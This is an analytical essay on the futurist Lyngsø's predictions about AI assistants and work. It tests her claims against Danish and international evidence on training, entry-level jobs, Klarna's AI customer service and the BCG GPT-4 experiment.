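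Lyngsø told the same podcast in 2022 that AI repeats the patterns already present in society, so a biased society will get more bias. Treating employees individually makes this bias harder to discover. If "everyone will be treated the same by being treated differently", as Future Navigator puts it, two colleagues with different hours and tasks cannot easily tell whether the difference reflects their needs or their manager's prejudice.

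Personal data can also be used to override a person's wishes. Future Navigator's summary of the Erhverv+ interview describes a hypothetical person who wants to work from home four days a week. Their "digital twin", a computer model of them, indicates that they need at least three days in the office for social contact. The advice may be sound, but it could quickly become an instruction if the employer owns the twin.

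### Education and retraining

The most radical idea about education linked to Lyngsø is that microchips and implanted memories will replace traditional schooling. It appears only in Future Navigator's teaser for the Naked Scientists programme about 2100, with no explanation of how it would work, so it is best treated as speculation. It also conflicts with her other advice, because nobody would need a year off to retrain if an implant could supply the skills for a new trade.

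Her more practical ideas concern adults. Future Navigator's *This is what your future office will look like* compares the office of 2030 to a fitness centre, where people continually learn and become stronger "mentally, physically, and socially". In the FORA interview, she recommends that Denmark's evening schools, which offer classes to adults in their free time, attract a wider mix of people because she thinks diverse groups are the most innovative.

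Danish researchers broadly agree that people must keep learning, but they are more specific than Lyngsø about who should provide the education. In *Generativ kunstig intelligens og fremtidens arbejdsmarked*, a University of Copenhagen report, Hau (2024) points to the Danish safety net, as the economy ministry does, and to the funds that support further education. Some employees can already take paid time off for a course they choose themselves, which is probably the closest existing equivalent to Lyngsø's breaks. Hau recommends technical AI skills together with critical thinking, communication and adaptability, without assuming that machines lack these human abilities.

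The best evidence on how AI changes skill requirements comes from Germany. Kjeldsen, in *AI og effekten på jobs, kompetencekrav og løn*, describes a study that used surveys of about 20,000 workers in each of 2006, 2012 and 2018. The more exposed a job was to robots in 2010, the more its tasks and skill requirements had changed by 2018. Jobs more exposed to AI had changed less. The researchers suggest that robots take over whole tasks at once, whereas AI is introduced gradually as an aid. Exposure to AI raised pay on average, but it was associated with lower pay for people who stayed in the same job while its content changed a great deal.

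Kjeldsen concludes that the main risk is a mismatch between tasks, skills and pay, and that workers need much more continuing training. The pay results support this, but the German data predate generative AI, so they cannot show how quickly skill requirements are changing now. She recommends training tailored to each industry and profession, especially for office and knowledge workers. She notes that Danish politicians widely support such training but have introduced few measures to provide it.

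In B.T.'s *Ekspert er optimistisk trods frygt for AI på arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), Frederik Olsen, an analyst at the labour movement's think tank, also calls for investment in further training. Companies may not provide all of it themselves. Employers told the World Economic Forum that 64 of every 100 workers will need training by 2032, and that they expect to train 31 of them in their current roles and retrain 19 for new ones. Only 14 percent of employers expect training to pay for itself within three months. A long break chosen by the employee would be even harder to justify to an employer, so Lyngsø's model would probably need public money or union funds.

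Choosing what to study has also become harder. Carsten Scheibye, who helps run the graduate diploma programmes at Copenhagen Business School, told CBS that the school used to promise companies that its graduates were trained for a specific job, profession or industry, but that it finds this promise increasingly difficult to keep. This supports Lyngsø's emphasis on general abilities over a fixed profession, at least for business students.

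Many skilled workers lost their jobs when robots arrived, but their position is now very different, according to *Eksperter melder ud* (Vibjerg, 2026). The article, published in the newspaper Jyllands-Posten on 23 November 2026, covers the jobs that experts consider safest. In *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that plumbers rank near the bottom of several lists of exposure to AI, and that American projections show growing demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks through 2035. He warns that these jobs are not immune, since software can take over their paperwork and planning long before robots can do the physical work.

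This is nearly the opposite of the future in the Naked Scientists summary, where robots do the hard physical work and people earn their living through empathy and ideas. AI has become good at writing sympathetic messages and devising new mathematics, while plumbing remains difficult to automate. Home care fits both accounts because an aide needs manual skill and an understanding of the person she is helping. A young Dane who followed Lyngsø's advice would do well to learn a practical trade too.

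## How AI assistants changed her argument

In interviews from around 2018, Lyngsø talked about robots taking over heavy and repetitive work. Since 2024 she has talked mostly about AI assistants that draft documents, coach new employees and contact customers. The shift began before ChatGPT, and one part of her argument has hardly changed.

### From robots to butlers

In its summary of the Naked Scientists interview, Future Navigator tells readers to stop worrying about losing their jobs, because robots will do the "hard work" and people will work in ways that suit them individually.

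By November 2020 Lyngsø was already writing about office work. In an article under her own name, she predicted that algorithms would take over accountants' existing tasks, and that accountants would instead advise clients on loans and investments and check that the data behind the advice was valid and ethical. She expected supermarket cashiers to create a pleasant atmosphere and suggest what to cook. She wrote that machines would never provide empathy, curiosity, vision or ethics, but that people would work with "the insights and support" of machines. So she was describing machines as partners two years before ChatGPT.

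One of her most checkable forecasts comes from the Erhverv+ interview of about 2021, in which Future Navigator predicted that within five years a chatbot like Apple's Siri would listen in, understand what a shopper needed and pick the right app or loyalty card without any typing. *From returns to restaurant bookings*, published by the Swedish payments company Klarna in November 2026, announced a waiting list for an assistant that finds a product at the best price and buys it. Customers still have to message the assistant through WhatsApp or iMessage, so her forecast was right about the direction and only slightly early.

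She gave her Luxembourg talk on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The programme covered chatbots alongside quantum computers, robots and the metaverse. Delano's guest author reports that Lyngsø was confident people would spend much more time in virtual reality. She also warned that deepfakes, lifelike fake recordings of real people, could lead to more scams and fake news. She wanted the public to decide together how to use such technology.

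In 2024 she told the Datacenter Forum, an industry event, that AI had gone from "nice to have" to "need to have". *The Future is Now*, Future Navigator's summary of the talk, adds that she placed AI beside Wi-Fi at the bottom of Maslow's hierarchy, a ranking of human needs that starts with food and water. Her audience had a commercial interest in that message, since data centres earn more when people use more AI. She has also worked for the organisers, and a Datacenter Forum programme lists her as host of the opening session.

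That December she predicted that in 2025 everyone would get an AI "butler" to help balance work, family and leisure, and that AI would move from dialogue to action. AI agents did start to carry out tasks, but her prediction that everyone would get one was far too optimistic. In February 2025 Future Navigator summarised her interview with the Danish magazine Kom, in which she described personal assistants that listen to people's work habits and suggest improvements.

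Lyngsø has claimed since 2018 that machines free people to be more human. In the Kom summary, AI frees time for emotional intelligence and personal growth. Her examples have changed more than the claim has, and they now include assistants that offer encouragement and build relationships with customers, which she used to treat as people's work.

### Five cases from the Datacenter Forum

Lyngsø's talk included the example of a Danish labour union whose staff were sceptical of AI at first but came to love it. A union representative said job training that once took two and a half years now took four to five months, a cut of more than 80 percent. Future Navigator names neither the union nor the software, so the representative's word is the only evidence for the cut.

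The claim is plausible for some kinds of work. A new union adviser has to learn long collective agreements, and an AI assistant that finds the right clause could let her answer a routine question about holiday pay within weeks. She would still have to notice when a member asks about holiday pay because he is afraid his employer wants to dismiss him. Five months is easy to believe if "trained" means ready for routine questions, but to know whether advisers can handle a dismissal alone by then, the union would need to compare the mistakes of those who trained with and without AI.

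In her second example, young lawyers become "billable" sooner, meaning their firm can charge clients for their time. AI helps with research and prepares documents, but the lawyer still has to check the result and take responsibility for the advice. Future Navigator names no firm and gives no figures.

AI can make a young lawyer useful sooner, but it also leaves a firm that bills by the hour with fewer hours to sell. A ten-hour contract review at 1,500 kroner an hour costs the client 15,000 kroner. If AI cuts the work to four hours, the bill falls to 6,000. The firm may then need fewer young lawyers unless it charges a fixed price or finds more clients.

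The sales bot Elsie contacts potential customers on LinkedIn, chats with them about conferences they have attended and books meetings. A human salesperson then meets a customer who is already interested. Future Navigator gives no figures for how many people reply or buy, and does not say whether they know that Elsie is a program. Whether they know matters because Lyngsø had warned two years earlier about technology that imitates people. Elsie also makes the friendly small talk that, in Lyngsø's theory, would be left to the salesperson.

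Klarna's customer service is much better documented. In 2024, OpenAI, whose technology Klarna used, published the assistant's first-month results. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and done work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. Customers solved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with human agents. The same announcement estimated a $40 million profit improvement for 2024, which matches Lyngsø's claim that the service generated millions in profits.

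In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He now wanted customers to always be able to reach a human. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which agents log in and work remotely. Siemiatkowski hoped these agents would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents.

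Klarna kept using AI, however. It still did not replace most employees who left, and by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* reports that the company shrank from about 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, while average pay rose by nearly 60 percent. It attributes the reduction to a hiring freeze and normal departures, though Customer Experience Dive also mentions layoffs. Average pay may have risen partly because lower-paid staff left.

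Klarna's example supports Lyngsø's belief that customers want a person's help with difficult problems, and the company is willing to pay for that help. But some of the people doing this "more human" work are freelancers who log in for shifts, and the company as a whole employs about half as many people as before.

Her last case is about Danish social workers who use AI for administration so they can concentrate on listening. Future Navigator asks readers to imagine a social worker talking to a child about life at home while an AI in the background makes sure she asks the right questions. The worker still has to earn the child's trust and judge whether the child is safe. The company offers no evidence on how much time the software saves or whether children get better help.

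Even if AI did save social workers time, they would not necessarily spend more of it with families. For example, a social worker with 20 families who works 37 hours a week and spends 15 of them on paperwork would have 66 minutes a week for each family. If AI cut the paperwork to 9 hours, each family would get 84 minutes. But if the municipality then gave her 24 families, her paperwork would grow too, and each family would get about 65 minutes, slightly less than before AI. Her manager therefore decides whether AI makes the job more human. Tænketanken Mandag Morgen put a similar question to a national summit on labour in September 2026, asking what people should spend their time on once technology has taken over some of their tasks.

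### The 43 and 17 percent

Lyngsø told the forum that AI makes young workers 43 percent more efficient and experienced employees 17 percent. Future Navigator gives no source, but the same two figures appear in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, randomly assigned to work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4.

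On work that suited the AI, consultants who had it completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced results of more than 40 percent higher quality, according to the research database Empirical Economics of AI. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an initial test improved by 43 percent, while those in the top half improved by 17 percent.

If this is Lyngsø's source, she or her company reported a finding about skill as one about age. The experiment grouped people by how well they did on a first test, not by age. Those who did well gained 17 percent, and those who did badly gained 43 percent. The percentages measure the quality of the work, so "efficiency" is also misleading. The experiment does not show that youth itself brings a larger gain, though young employees may often be less skilled at a job than older colleagues.

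The gap in gains between the two groups may also be partly luck. Some consultants probably landed in the bottom half because they did unusually badly on the first task, and they would have improved on the next one even without AI. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in its account of the later published version, gives smaller gains of 31 percent for the bottom half and 11 percent for the top half. The bottom half still gained more, but these newer figures are better to cite today than Lyngsø's.

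With those gains, a consultant who scores 4 out of 10 would rise to 5.2, and one who scores 6 would rise to 6.7, narrowing the gap from 2 points to about 1.4. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, compared this levelling in his newsletter One Useful Thing to the arrival of the steam shovel, after which it hardly mattered which miners were best at digging. He added that AI had not yet levelled skills to that extent.

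The researchers also included a task they expected the AI to fail. The AI got the numbers right but missed an important clue in interview notes, and many consultants trusted its conclusion. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. MIT Sloan reports that even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which tasks the AI would get wrong. Current models are much better than GPT-4 and would probably solve many tasks it failed. But a union adviser who learns her job in five months with an assistant has also had less practice at noticing its mistakes.

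Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results show that better work in an experiment does not automatically lead to higher pay. In *Kompetencer, tempo og fordeling*, Hau (2026) argues that AI could even weaken the position of experienced staff in Danish pay negotiations, because skills justify higher pay only if they make a visible difference. He also lists rhetoric about acceleration as a challenge to the Danish labour-market model. Future Navigator's advice after Lyngsø's talk to "hop on that racing horse" is an example of such rhetoric.

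### A co-worker in your pocket

Lyngsø made her clearest direct statement about AI assistants in *Working Towards the Future*, a report from around early 2024 by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian company that sells IT and AI services. "You will always have a coach/co-worker in your pocket," she told TCS. She said it might be a copy of your boss or someone else who can help. She also expected AI to improve hybrid work and even to read thoughts, which would help teams cooperate and innovate.

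TCS surveyed futurists, executives and other people who study the future for a living. Of these, 90 percent were optimistic about AI's effect on work, 72 percent expected it to improve employees' health and wellbeing, and 75 percent expected it to help small businesses reach new markets. These figures describe the whole group, so they cannot be used as Lyngsø's own forecasts.

They are also weak evidence about the future. TCS names 15 participants and says others were anonymous, but gives no total. If there were 20, each would account for 5 percentage points. Most participants advise on change or manage it, and TCS used generative AI to help analyse their answers and draft the report.

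Future Navigator's post about the survey adds Lyngsø's own prediction that AI will greatly benefit jobs in journalism, marketing, sales and teaching by combining different skills and improving communication. The survey partly overlaps with this, since 43 percent of participants thought marketing and communications would be the first field to see a positive transformation. But a quick transformation doesn't necessarily benefit the people in the job, since a marketing department could produce twice as many campaigns with half the staff. The Danish chatbot study, which included journalists and teachers, found no clear gain in pay.

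Bas-Wohlert (2025) reports in *Danish brewer adds AI 'colleagues' to human team* that the Danish brewer Royal Unibrew gave five AI co-workers in marketing names, faces and email addresses. One of them, Athena, guides an analyst through old market reports that the analyst used to search herself. The marketing director says that staff contribute creativity, empathy and knowledge of customers, which is almost exactly Lyngsø's division of work.

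Use of the assistants quadrupled when the company added pictures, according to the director. That shows people like a colleague with a face, but not whether the beer sells better. One manager warned staff to be critical of everything the brand assistant produces. The company can also do more analysis in-house, which helps its own employees but may take work from outside agencies. Jan Damsgaard of Copenhagen Business School told Bas-Wohlert that researchers know little about what happens when someone's closest colleague is an AI, or when a human colleague comes into conflict with one.

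### Faster training and fewer first jobs

Lyngsø presents shorter training as good news for newcomers, and it is for those who get hired. The TCS report is also hopeful. It predicts that AI assistants will check new employees' work for errors and make up for their lack of experience. Ninety percent of its participants expected entry-level jobs to be very different. Future Navigator's post says the other 10 percent thought these jobs might vanish, but TCS does not give that figure.

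Some of the named participants were much gloomier than the averages suggest. The consultant Gayemarie Brown expected AI to replace most entry-level jobs, and Paul Bailo, another consultant, expected it to eliminate the simple ones. The futurist Jamais Cascio thought AI could take over most entry-level jobs, though some would survive as long as customers preferred a human.

Faster training can reduce the number of trainee posts even if employers hire as many people as before. A union that needs four new advisers a year and trains each for 30 months has ten trainees at any time (4 × 2.5). If training takes five months, it has fewer than two (4 × 5/12). Trainee posts would fall sharply in the statistics, even though the union still hired four young people a year. Employers might even hire more newcomers, since each would earn back their salary sooner.

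So far the Danish evidence weighs against the idea that AI is mainly helping young people into work. The central bank found that small firms that adopted AI hired less, and people looking for their first job depend on vacancies more than people who already have one. The research on young job seekers that Uniavisen reported is consistent with this. None of this proves that shorter training caused the decline.

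Employers also report that AI is changing entry-level work. Cognizant, an IT services company, and Pearson, an education company, surveyed 750 HR leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom and India and published the results in June 2026. The HR leaders estimated that AI already handled 33 percent of entry-level tasks. Of those surveyed, 96 percent expected entry-level jobs to become jobs supervising AI within five years, and 94 percent expected AI to create new entry-level roles. These estimates and expectations do not measure how many young people have jobs.

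Supervising AI is an odd first job. People Matters points out in its coverage of the survey that newcomers used to learn from tasks such as gathering information, writing documentation and doing routine analysis, which are among the first that employers automate. A lawyer who has only approved an AI's drafts may overlook a missing clause that one who has drafted 50 contracts would probably notice.

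This may help explain why experienced employees are, according to economists at Aarhus University, often the most in demand when companies introduce AI. A company can save money by hiring people trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, nobody trains the next generation. Lyngsø's fast training would solve this problem only if it produced people who could work without the assistant when it was wrong.

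### Losing everything

Lyngsø's current keynote on superintelligence is less reassuring than her early interviews. Future Navigator writes in its description, "You can win, but you can also lose. Everything," and then promises a "fun and inspiring future". The warning is too vague to test, and the suggested response is to be prepared and curious.

The same description includes the question of whether people need an AI "bodyguard". In its post on the TCS survey, Future Navigator says such a program might provide real-time warnings, support, encouragement, security and advice. If an accountant received a video call from someone who looked like her director and demanded an urgent transfer, the bodyguard could warn her that the call came from an unknown account. This would be a sensible response to the deepfakes Lyngsø warned about in 2022.

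A bodyguard can do this only if it follows the accountant's calls and messages, so it matters who owns it. TCS found that 60 percent of participants expected employers to provide AI assistants, while 40 percent expected employees to bring their own. An employer who owned the bodyguard could use it to monitor the accountant. If she brought her own, it could send confidential company data to an outside supplier. Kevin Benedict, a futurist at TCS, expects people to have both kinds, one for private life and one with secure access to company data.

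Employees who have to buy their own assistant may also get a worse one than better-paid colleagues. FAOS, a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, warns that unequal access to generative AI could create new digital inequalities. It wants unions and employers to help shape the rules for AI at work, and suggests introducing the technology through collective agreements and workplace cooperation. Danish employees could use the same channels to negotiate who owns an assistant and what it may record.
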